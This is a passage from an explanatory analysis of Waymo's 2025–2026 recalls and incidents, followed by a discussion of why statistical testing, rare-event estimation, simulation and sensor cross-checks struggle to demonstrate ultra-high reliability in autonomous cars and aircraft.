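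The first known case was on 22 September 2025. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It recalled the 3,067 cars in December. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about a car in Georgia. The car had stopped for a school bus, then driven around the front of it, close to children getting off, according to NHTSA's opening summary. In Austin, Texas, the school district listed 19 violations, which Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, raised with Waymo in an email. At least five came after Waymo's supposed fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, though some may have involved cars still waiting for the update. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined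 a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

A case from the following January had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up pupils. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also records that five vehicles with human drivers passed the same bus. The November update had changed which rule took priority, so it could not have prevented a person's wrong answer.

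On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. According to the entry *NHTSA opened a recall query* in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, the inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the reported violations happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete.

That finding proves that the update did not end the violations, but it is weaker evidence that the update did nothing. The period from the first known case to the end of the update lasted eight weeks, and the period from then until the query lasted about 50. If, for example, 40 of 100 violations fell in the first period and 60 in the second, the weekly number would have dropped from 5 to 1.2, or to about 1.6 excluding 12 weeks of school holidays. The fleet was also growing, so the drop per trip would have been larger.

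To judge the update properly, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars encounter a stopped bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo for this number for each car, and for the criteria that let a remote assistant send a car past a bus. Waymo's internal safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the recall report gives no figures.

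### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists the episode among the company's software problems, along with traffic disruption during the city's Fourth of July fireworks.

The designers had anticipated dark traffic lights. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but that a car sometimes sends a remote assistant a request for confirmation before it crosses. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the outage. However, they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

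Such a system can quickly run short of people. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each car needs help once every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds. The 400 requests an hour take 200 minutes of work, which four people can handle. If every car then meets a dark junction and asks for help every five minutes, there are 9,600 requests an hour, and the company needs 80 people. The rule "ask when unsure" is sensible for one car, but for a fleet it depends on the environment assumption that the cars will not all be unsure at the same time, which is false during a power cut.

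Remote staff also cannot solve every problem that reaches them. Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site that cites TechCrunch, describes a grass fire beside a Californian freeway in August 2025, where police were directing traffic to reverse. A Waymo car could not do so, so a remote assistant called 911, and an officer spent about 30 minutes moving the car by hand.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but still drove in. Engadget reports in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio, Texas.

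Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because, on faster roads, they slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes that might be impassable. The company described this defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) but did not explain why the software worked this way. One plausible reason is that most water on a road is shallow, and a car that stops in fast traffic for every large puddle will eventually cause a rear-end collision. Slowing down is a compromise between the risk of a collision and the risk of driving into deep water, but where the water is deep, the car needs to stop.

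Waymo's first remedy narrowed the cars' operational design domain without changing how they responded to water. On the day of the event, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Such a restriction is only as reliable as the forecast and map it uses. CBS News reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Those may have been slower streets that the April restriction did not cover.

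### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Within six months, its cars had driven into freeway construction zones at least 13 times. The company described two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

Six of the cases were in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. The cars failed to recognise signs closing the entry ramps and drove past them into construction zones that were on the road authorities' plans. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between the cones of a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. The report attributes this to the cars wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". That month, a passenger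 told CBS News that their car had sped up among construction signs and lights, with police in the distance.

Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May and reported a recall to NHTSA on 12 June, according to NHTSA's letter of acknowledgement. The recall covered the 3,871 cars that could use freeways without a driver. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in such a zone. Waymo gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had strayed into a zone, and took steps to identify planned roadworks in advance.

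The software reached the first cars on 16 June and the last on 29 June. The recall report dates the return to freeways from 25 June, while Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts it in July. The report is the better source, but both dates could be right if the return was gradual.

The incursions then resumed. Waymo counted eight cases of cars in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to the later recall documents reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The eight probably include three cars that entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic and briefly drove on the shoulder. The company updated its software the same day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway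 lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 9 November, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state on 11 November. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the incursions had continued after an earlier restriction and corrections. Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), though the order became public only on 17 November. The ban lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other such situations.

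The counts give little sign that the June remedy made incursions less frequent. Waymo counted 13 in about six months of public freeway service before the pause in May, and at least 11 in the four and a half months after service resumed, or slightly more than two a month in both periods. The number of freeway trips probably grew between the two periods, since Waymo added Miami in May and Austin in September, so the rate per trip may have fallen. Waymo has not published the number of freeway trips, and its two counts may use slightly different definitions.

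### The November recalls

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation cars, apparently its entire driverless fleet. One concerns the closed freeway lanes. At the end of the month the company was still working on a remedy, and its cars were staying off freeways.

The other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026 an officer at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. An order to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight, but the software evidently did not retain it, much as Uber's test car discarded a pedestrian's earlier movements each time it reclassified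 her. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, six months after the crash and two weeks before the public heard of the recall.

### Foresight, recognition and response

The table sorts Waymo's cases by whether the failure was in foresight, recognition or response. The reports do not list what the designers had considered, so the second column is based on whether the cars already had some behaviour for the situation.

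| Case | Had designers provided for it? | Did the car recognise it? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes | Yes | The rule against blocking buses overrode the rule to stay stopped |
| School bus, January 2026 | Yes | Partly: it stopped and asked | A remote assistant gave the wrong answer |
| Power cut, December 2025 | For single dark lights, but not for so many at once | Yes | Requests for help outran the staff |
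| Flooded road, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | The car slowed but did not stop |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Probably | No | The cars drove past closure signs |
| Bay Area lanes, May 2026 | Probably | In some cases | Avoiding other hazards came first, or the cars did not recognise the zone |
| Officer directing traffic, May 2026 | Yes | Until traffic hid the officer | The car did not keep to the order |

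Only the Phoenix cases are clearly failures of recognition. In most of the others, the car detected the important fact but then did the wrong thing, usually because a second rule conflicted with the right response. Better sensors would not have helped with the school buses or the flood.

Whether Waymo foresaw these hazards, all of them familiar to any driver, depends on how finely one describes them. The designers foresaw school buses, but evidently not that new prediction software would treat one as a vehicle waiting for the car to move. Any situation can look anticipated or new, depending on how much detail the description includes. For a designer, the useful level of detail is the one at which the right response changes, and in several of these cases nobody had found it before the cars were on the road.

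### Crash rates compared with human drivers

All of this happened in a fleet that crashes less often than human drivers do, by every comparison Waymo has published. *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that the company's data in May 2025 showed 81% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, 78% fewer that caused an injury and 62% fewer that were reported to police than human drivers had over the same distance. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was citing 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes.

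Waymo's researchers obtain such figures by dividing the fleet's crashes by its driverless miles. They compare the result with a rate for human drivers that they estimate mainly from police crash records in the same areas, adjusted for the kinds of road and for minor crashes that people never report. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, and the adjustments involve judgement, but US rules oblige it to report crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check the count. A comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which used insurance claims instead of police records, also favoured the driverless cars by a wide margin. The advantage is large enough that moderate errors in the human rate would not remove it.

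Independent figures are scarcer. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though the number of its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*). This analysis compares Waymo's crash rate with its own earlier rate rather than with that of human drivers. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California in 2026 up to 19 November. Because that count isn't adjusted for the miles each company drove, it mostly reflects the size of Waymo's fleet.

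Waymo was giving 250,000 paid rides a week in May 2025 and over half a million a week in November 2026. Its cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025. At half a million trips a week, the 11 closed-lane cases between 1 October and 9 November 2026 amount to about one in 260,000 trips. But most trips don't use a freeway, and most freeway trips don't encounter a closed lane. The rate that matters for safety is how often a car that encounters a closed lane drives into it, and the published figures are not enough to calculate it.

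### Why a good average can hide repeated failures

An average over all miles gives each situation a weight equal to its share of the driving. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles everywhere, and that a driverless fleet has 0.8 in ordinary traffic. Suppose also that one mile in 10,000 runs through some unusual situation in which the driverless cars crash at 100 times the human rate, or 400 times per million miles. The fleet's average is then

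0.9999 × 0.8 + 0.0001 × 400 ≈ 0.84,

which is still 79% below the human rate. A passenger choosing between this fleet and an average human driver would be right to choose the fleet. A road worker who spends every night in the unusual situation would not want its cars nearby.

Waymo's published averages contain even less information about the situations in its recalls, because most of these cases ended without a crash. The 12 school-bus citations and the 11 closed-lane cases of last autumn do not count towards a crash rate. Nobody was hurt, but that may have depended on where the children and workers happened to be standing. Much of the fleet's mileage also predates November 2025, when Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, so the long-run average describes city streets better than freeways.

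Identical software also makes failures cluster. Five Waymo cars drove into closed zones in Phoenix on one day in April, and seven did so in the Bay Area on one day in May. If a human driver overlooks a closure sign, the next driver will probably see it, but the next Waymo car has the same software and often the same view, so it is likely to repeat the mistake. The backup computer on Ariane 501 likewise failed in the same way as the active one. Shared software also makes repair easier, because one correct update changes every car, while human drivers who pass school buses can't all be corrected at once.

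### Gaps in the fleet record

Regulators and the public learn mainly of events that somebody noticed. The duty to report crashes does not cover every near miss. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arms, which partly explains why so many of the known cases come from Austin. A car that passes a bus without a camera, in a city where nobody complains, may not appear in any public record. Waymo finds some of these cases through its own monitoring, including one on 22 September 2025 that led to no citation, but the company decides what to look for.

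On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. Waymo told NHTSA that the child had minor injuries, and both NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. Crash statistics count this as one injury crash. They cannot show whether the car should have been specified to drive more slowly with children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars all around.

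The software also changes while the evidence accumulates. The hundred million miles were driven under a series of software releases, and the August 2025 release introduced a fault that earlier ones had not shown. Only the miles driven since the latest update are direct evidence about the current software, and those are comparatively few. Earlier miles are still some evidence if most of the software is unchanged, but the school-bus case shows how a change to one part can alter the behaviour of another.

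Finally, Waymo chooses where its cars drive. When it withdraws them from flood-prone roads or freeways, the number of failures there falls whether or not the software has improved. Withdrawing them protects people and was a reasonable response to both problems, but it also stops Waymo from collecting evidence of how its driverless cars perform on those roads. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can brake or steer away before a car enters a closed lane. To learn what the car would have done alone, the company has to reconstruct each intervention in simulation or let driverless cars back onto the freeway.

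## Why testing and listing cannot cover every situation

Three short calculations show how much driving or flying it would take to prove cars or aircraft safe, with engineers fixing each situation they handle badly as it turns up. The calculations also show why the amount depends on how the remaining risk is spread across kinds of situation.

### How long a failure-free test has to run

Nobody can predict when the world will trigger a specification error, so statisticians treat the resulting failures as random events. The simplest model gives the system a constant failure rate λ, the average number of failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is then

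e^(−λt),

where e is about 2.718. A system that fails once per 1,000 hours on average has a 37% chance of getting through a 1,000-hour test, so a pass proves little. It has only a 1% chance of getting through 4,600 hours.

Testers claim 99% confidence that a system is better than some limit if a system exactly at the limit would have had a 1% chance of passing. Setting e^(−λt) to 0.01 and solving for t gives

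t = ln(100) / λ ≈ 4.6 / λ,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, t is 4.6 billion failure-free hours. One aircraft would need about 525,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 1,500. At 95% confidence the 4.6 becomes 3.0. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give both figures as a general rule.

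Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot demonstrate such levels of reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a tester would wait an average of 10 billion hours to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that if an observer with no prior opinion sees a system run for t hours without failure, the odds are even that it will run for another t hours. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must therefore first watch the system run that long without failing.

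The same calculation works for cars, with miles in place of hours. Drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3.0 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives the same figure for 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough for the same test. Waymo's record can therefore support claims about injuries long before it can support equally firm claims about deaths.

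A death during the test increases the number of miles required. Using a slightly different benchmark of one death per 85 million miles, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) calculate in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* that a test must last 255 million miles if there are no deaths, 403 million if there is one, and 535 million if there are two. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, would require about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would need 400 years to drive.

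The software engineer Derek Jones called the 400-year estimate "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the calculation concerns whether to allow mass operation. Jones's fleet could exist only after that decision. Both points are sound, and together they mean that the public supplies much of the evidence by riding in the cars or sharing the road with them.

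Systems that act only occasionally are easier to test. A reactor's emergency shutdown system might be required to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By Ladkin and Littlewood's rule, 46,000 simulated demands without a failure would show this at 99% confidence. This shortcut does not work for flight controls, which respond to ten or more inputs every second.

All of these figures depend on future use resembling the test. Ladkin and Littlewood require the distribution of inputs to be identical, not merely similar. Some critical software, for example, has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. If the combination never arose in the old installation but sometimes arises in the new one, a perfect record from the old one can't be used to predict the resulting failures. Ladkin and Littlewood also require testers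 to detect every failure, but a tester who judges an autopilot by its specification would pass the one with the frozen altimeter.

### Kinds of event that nobody has seen yet

Engineers can also ask how complete their list of situations is. Suppose a test fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and an analyst has sorted them into kinds, such as "mattress on the road" or "officer waving traffic through a red light". Exactly 400 kinds appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is

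(kinds seen once) / (all events seen) = 400 / 10,000 = 4%.

Of the 10,000 events in the log, 400 are the only ones of their kind. Each of those would have been new to somebody who had seen only the other 9,999. An event picked at random from the log therefore has a 4% chance of being new in this sense, and the next event from the same source has about the same chance of being new.

Good and Alan Turing devised the method while working on German Enigma ciphers, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012). Although the method is simple, its worst-case mean squared error is only about 0.6 divided by the number of events, according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017). For 10,000 events, this corresponds to an error of about 0.8 percentage points.

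*STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. The paper treats kinds of program behaviour as species and estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a new one. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to machine learning by also counting situations that appear too few times in the data for the model to handle reliably.

The estimate gives the chance of something new, but not what it will be or whether it will be dangerous, and most new kinds of roadside debris are harmless. The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst sorts events. If "mattress on the road" becomes "blue mattress on a wet road at dusk", more kinds appear only once and the estimate rises. With enough detail, every event is unique and the estimate reaches 100%. The method also assumes that events arrive independently from an unchanging source, and a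 hundred reports from one flood violate that assumption.

Like testing, the formula is limited by the number of events observed. With 10,000 events, the smallest estimate it can give above zero is one in 10,000. If no kind of event appears exactly once, it gives zero, but that estimate still has a margin of error. Supporting an estimate near one in a billion would take roughly a billion events.

### Many rare kinds against a few common ones

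The chance of meeting a new kind of situation falls more slowly when the remaining kinds are rarer. Imagine two systems that each fail once per 1,000 hours. One has 100 common faults, each causing one failure per 100,000 hours. The other has 1,000 rare faults, each causing one failure per million hours. Engineers run both systems for 100,000 hours and perfectly fix every fault that causes a failure.

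| | 100 common faults | 1,000 rare faults |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate before the test | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Chance that a given fault stays hidden | e^(−1) ≈ 37% | e^(−0.1) ≈ 90% |
| Faults found and fixed, on average | 63 | 95 |
| Share of the original risk remaining | 37% | 90% |
| Failure rate after the test | 1 per 2,700 hours | 1 per 1,100 hours |

The engineers working on the rare faults fix more faults but achieve much less, so a manager who judged progress by the number of fixes would prefer the wrong project.

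Engineers can tell whether a system's faults are common or rare by checking the test log for repeats. If they left all the faults in place, each system would fail about 100 times during the test. About 37 of those failures would come from faults seen only once if the faults were common, and about 90 if they were rare. The Good–Turing estimate would therefore be 37% or 90%, which is also the share of the risk that would remain after engineers fixed the faults they had seen. A team that fixes each fault as soon as it appears loses this evidence, unless it replays its recorded drives with the old software.

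Koopman argues that driving resembles the system with rare faults. Koopman and colleagues reason that removing even many defects from an almost endless supply of rarely triggered ones does little for safety. A distribution has a heavy tail when very rare kinds of event together make up much of the total. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that if hazards are distributed this way, a company might be unable to afford to find enough of the unknown ones, even if its car handles all the known ones well.

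Older software shows a similar pattern. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between its 40th and 130th failures. That improvement of less than fourfold took a twelvefold increase in total testing time. Testing tends to find frequent faults early, so the remaining faults are harder to find and removing them improves reliability less. In data that E. N. Adams published in 1984 on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

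Listing situations in advance is difficult because the number of combinations grows quickly with each added condition. Thirty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, low sun and a cyclist ahead, combine in just over a billion ways. A cluster of computers could simulate them all, but the simulations would cover only those thirty conditions. Koopman and colleagues distinguish corner cases, which are combinations of ordinary conditions, from edge cases, which are rare and need special design work. An icy road with low sun and heavy traffic is a corner case, and it is an edge case only if the combination defeats a system that copes with each condition separately. Some edge cases are not combinations, and test designers are unlikely to list the ones that look unremarkable to people, such as a light haze that makes the car's perception fail.

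Nobody has shown how much of real driving consists of rare situations. Waymo's recalls mostly concern situations that recur, such as closed freeway lanes, which suggests that common faults still account for some of its remaining risk. But recalls are a biased sample, because a fault that has appeared only once is less likely to lead to one. A rare event can also affect many cars at once. Halloween fills a city's streets with pedestrians in costume on a single evening, and a flood or power cut can affect much of a fleet. Engineers then have no time to fix a fault before it appears in many cars.

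### Evidence from before the test

The calculation for failure-free testing uses only the test results, although nobody builds an aircraft or a driverless car without other reasons to think it safe. Bayesian statistics expresses those reasons as a prior probability, set before the test, and updates it with the results. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few engineers could justify those probabilities.

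Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car meets its design goal of one hundredth of the human death rate, and has no opinion about the other 10%. The method makes the least favourable assumption about that 10%, which is that a car that misses its goal has a death rate just above the human rate, because a worse car would be easier to detect.

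The odds before the test are 9 to 1 in the car's favour. The assessor wants 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver, which is 19 to 1, so the test must multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Each death-free mile raises them slightly, because a bad car would have been a little more likely to kill someone. The distance needed is

ln(2.1) / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles,

where 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ is the difference between the two death rates per mile. That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who is only 10% sure starts at 1 to 9 and must multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. Deaths during the test are expensive under this method. In an example with 43 of them, the conservative calculation calls for 79 billion miles where the classical one needs 5 billion.

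Prior evidence helps much less at aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. If an assessor is 90% sure that an aircraft system fails only once in 100 billion hours, reaching 99% confidence that it meets the limit still takes about 2.4 billion hours of operation. A flight-test programme of 5,000 hours multiplies the assessor's odds by only 1.000005. Strigini says of the 1993 analysis that operation before certification added almost nothing to whatever people already claimed. Nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior, so the prior needs good support.

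Zhao and colleagues suggest that much of the confidence in an autonomous car's safety could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional means. A development method's good record provides weaker support. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and nothing else is known, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. A project counts as a success only if its system was ultra-reliable, which only a very long period of service could establish.

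In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao find that treating test results as independent can make a reliability claim extremely optimistic. Unreliable software may be very likely to pass a long test, for example if the test keeps presenting similar conditions. Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), describes cases in which a test record with no failures justifies less confidence than one with some failures.

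The records also have to show how a system failed. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a hazard. If the log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even while trying to use the data conservatively.

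### When the software or the world changes

Every calculation so far applies to one version of a system in one set of conditions. Aviation has traditionally kept the product unchanged so that this assumption holds. Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, reports that aircraft makers stockpile enough microprocessors for an estimated 50 years of production so that the certified hardware never changes, while Tesla updates its cars' software every month.

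After an update, how much the earlier miles count as evidence depends on what changed. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. For this reason, Koopman and colleagues would restart the count at zero after every fix, unless separate engineering analysis shows that the fix did no harm. But restarting also removes the failure from the record. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work by Littlewood and David Wright showing that it is more conservative to keep the whole record and assume that the fix achieved nothing. Suppose a car in the 255-million-mile test kills someone after 50 million miles. Restarting requires another 255 million miles, whereas keeping the death on the record requires another 353 million.

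A third option is to give old evidence partial credit. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses the example of a car that has driven through a winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor in the example is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios can then replace about 120 summer ones. Adding them to 200 clean summer scenarios raises confidence from 84% to 90%, and more winter driving after that adds little.

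Old evidence can even count against a system. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, an assessor is 80% sure that a second city is no more dangerous than the first. Clean miles in the first city initially reduce the number of clean miles needed in the second, but after a certain point they increase it. This is because a very long clean record suggests that the first city was exceptionally safe for the car, and the assessor began with a 20% doubt that the second would be as safe.

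### Simulation

Developers can test far more miles in simulation than on roads. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million. Simulation also allows rare events to be tested many times. If a pedestrian steps out at night once in 10,000 miles, developers can run that scene 10,000 times and weight the result by its true frequency. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this addresses the shortage of time in the original calculation. But the result then depends on whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that marks each run as a pass or a failure is right.

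Somebody also has to know that the scene exists and how often it occurs. An event missing from the simulator gets a weight of zero, however many billions of miles are simulated. Koopman and colleagues conclude that simulation does not reduce the road miles needed to discover rare events, although cars with human drivers can collect many of those miles. But records from those cars can miss situations that people avoid without noticing. If drivers habitually slow down before tight bends, the records will not show that an automatic braking system works badly there at speed.

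### Fewer situations, or fixes that cover more of them

Restricting the operational design domain can reduce risk without anyone having to find the faults. If a rule against driving in snow or on freeways excluded 900 of the 1,000 rare faults in the earlier example, the risk would fall by 90% at once. Testing and fixing would take 2.3 million hours to achieve the same reduction. Restriction works only for dangers tied to conditions that someone has named and the system can detect, so it would not help with the light haze.

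Engineers can also require less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs more protection must have a separate safety mechanism, and its designers must show that the software and this mechanism are unlikely to fail together.

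One weakness of the argument from rare faults is that it assumes every fault needs its own fix. A system that generalises can improve in many situations after learning from one. Suppose the 1,000 rare faults fall into 50 families of 20, and correcting any member repairs the whole family. Each family causes a failure once per 50,000 hours on average, so the chance that it goes undetected in 100,000 hours of testing is e^(−2), or about 14%. The test therefore leaves about 14% of the risk, compared with 90% when each fault needs its own fix. Human drivers cope with unfamiliar roads in much the same way, without a list of every situation they might meet.

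How far this helps depends on whether the system groups situations into the families that matter for safety. Engineers may regard two closed lanes as the same situation while the model treats them differently because of the colour of the cones. To find out, they would have to test more situations in the family, including some that did not prompt the correction. They would also have to check that retraining had not damaged behaviour elsewhere. Generalising may make a system much safer, but showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours still takes as many hours of testing as before.

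Sifakis would go further and let systems adapt while they operate, because he thinks designers can no longer guarantee every essential property in advance. An adaptive system might handle a changing world better than a fixed system would. But its failure rate could change with each adaptation, so assessors would need evidence about how it adapts as well as the behaviour they had already observed.

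## How well systems detect that a situation is unfamiliar

Testing can never cover every situation a system will meet in service, and *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives reasons why. People invent new objects after the system is built, companies deploy it in places its developers never considered, and attackers look for cases nobody prepared for. The paper proposes broad rules for these situations, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". A computer can apply that rule only if engineers have defined "cannot understand" as something it can measure.

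### Range limits and redundant sensors

Avionics systems have long used simple checks to detect abnormal sensor readings. A range check rejects a value that cannot be correct, such as an airspeed of minus 40 knots. A rate check rejects a value that changes too fast, such as an altitude that jumps 2,000 feet in a tenth of a second. A comparison check reads several sensors that measure the same thing and rejects the one that disagrees. These checks are fast and easy to verify, and they work regardless of why a sensor failed. However, a wrong value can pass a range or rate check if it is plausible, or a comparison check if enough of the other sensors share the error. The filter on Qantas 72 combined a comparison check with a time limit, but the spikes got through because of their timing.

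On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at about 4.5 degrees. A range check would have accepted that reading, a plausible angle for a climb. According to the interim report of Germany's accident investigation bureau, BFU (2015), the flight control computers compared each sensor with the average of all three, and at first the readings were close enough together to pass.

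The aircraft's stall protection lowers the nose when the angle of attack exceeds a limit, and that limit falls as the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) rises. Within minutes the limit dropped to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen readings. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain stopped the descent by pulling the sidestick fully back, then had to keep pulling to hold altitude.

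About a minute after the nose dropped, the computers detected a disagreement, but they rejected the third sensor, the only one still working. If the true angle were 1.5 degrees, for example, the average of 4.5, 4.5 and 1.5 would be 3.5, so the correct reading would be 2 degrees from the average and the frozen ones only 1. The fault message named sensor 3, and switching off its unit did not help. Technicians on the ground looked at the three values and suggested by text message that the other two sensors had frozen. The crew switched off the unit for one of those sensors 55 minutes after the upset, which disabled the stall protection, and the controls returned to normal.

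The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the same pair of sensors had frozen on an A320 near Perpignan in 2008 because water had entered them during rinsing three days earlier. The crew did not notice, and the aircraft crashed during a low-speed test, killing all seven people on board. Comparing sensors, like N-version programming, relies on the copies failing independently.

Other simple checks might have caught the frozen sensors on the A321. A vane in moving air rarely stays perfectly still, but these readings stayed constant for about an hour and a half. Marron and colleagues suggest a more general check, whether an action has had its expected result. The A321's nose went from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 degrees below it while two sensors registered no change. But this check needs a model of how the aircraft should respond, and errors in that model would cause false alarms.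 Regulators first ordered an emergency procedure for crews. In 2017 a US Department of Transportation rule required airlines to replace some of the sensors and test the heating of others.

### Three ways to score an image

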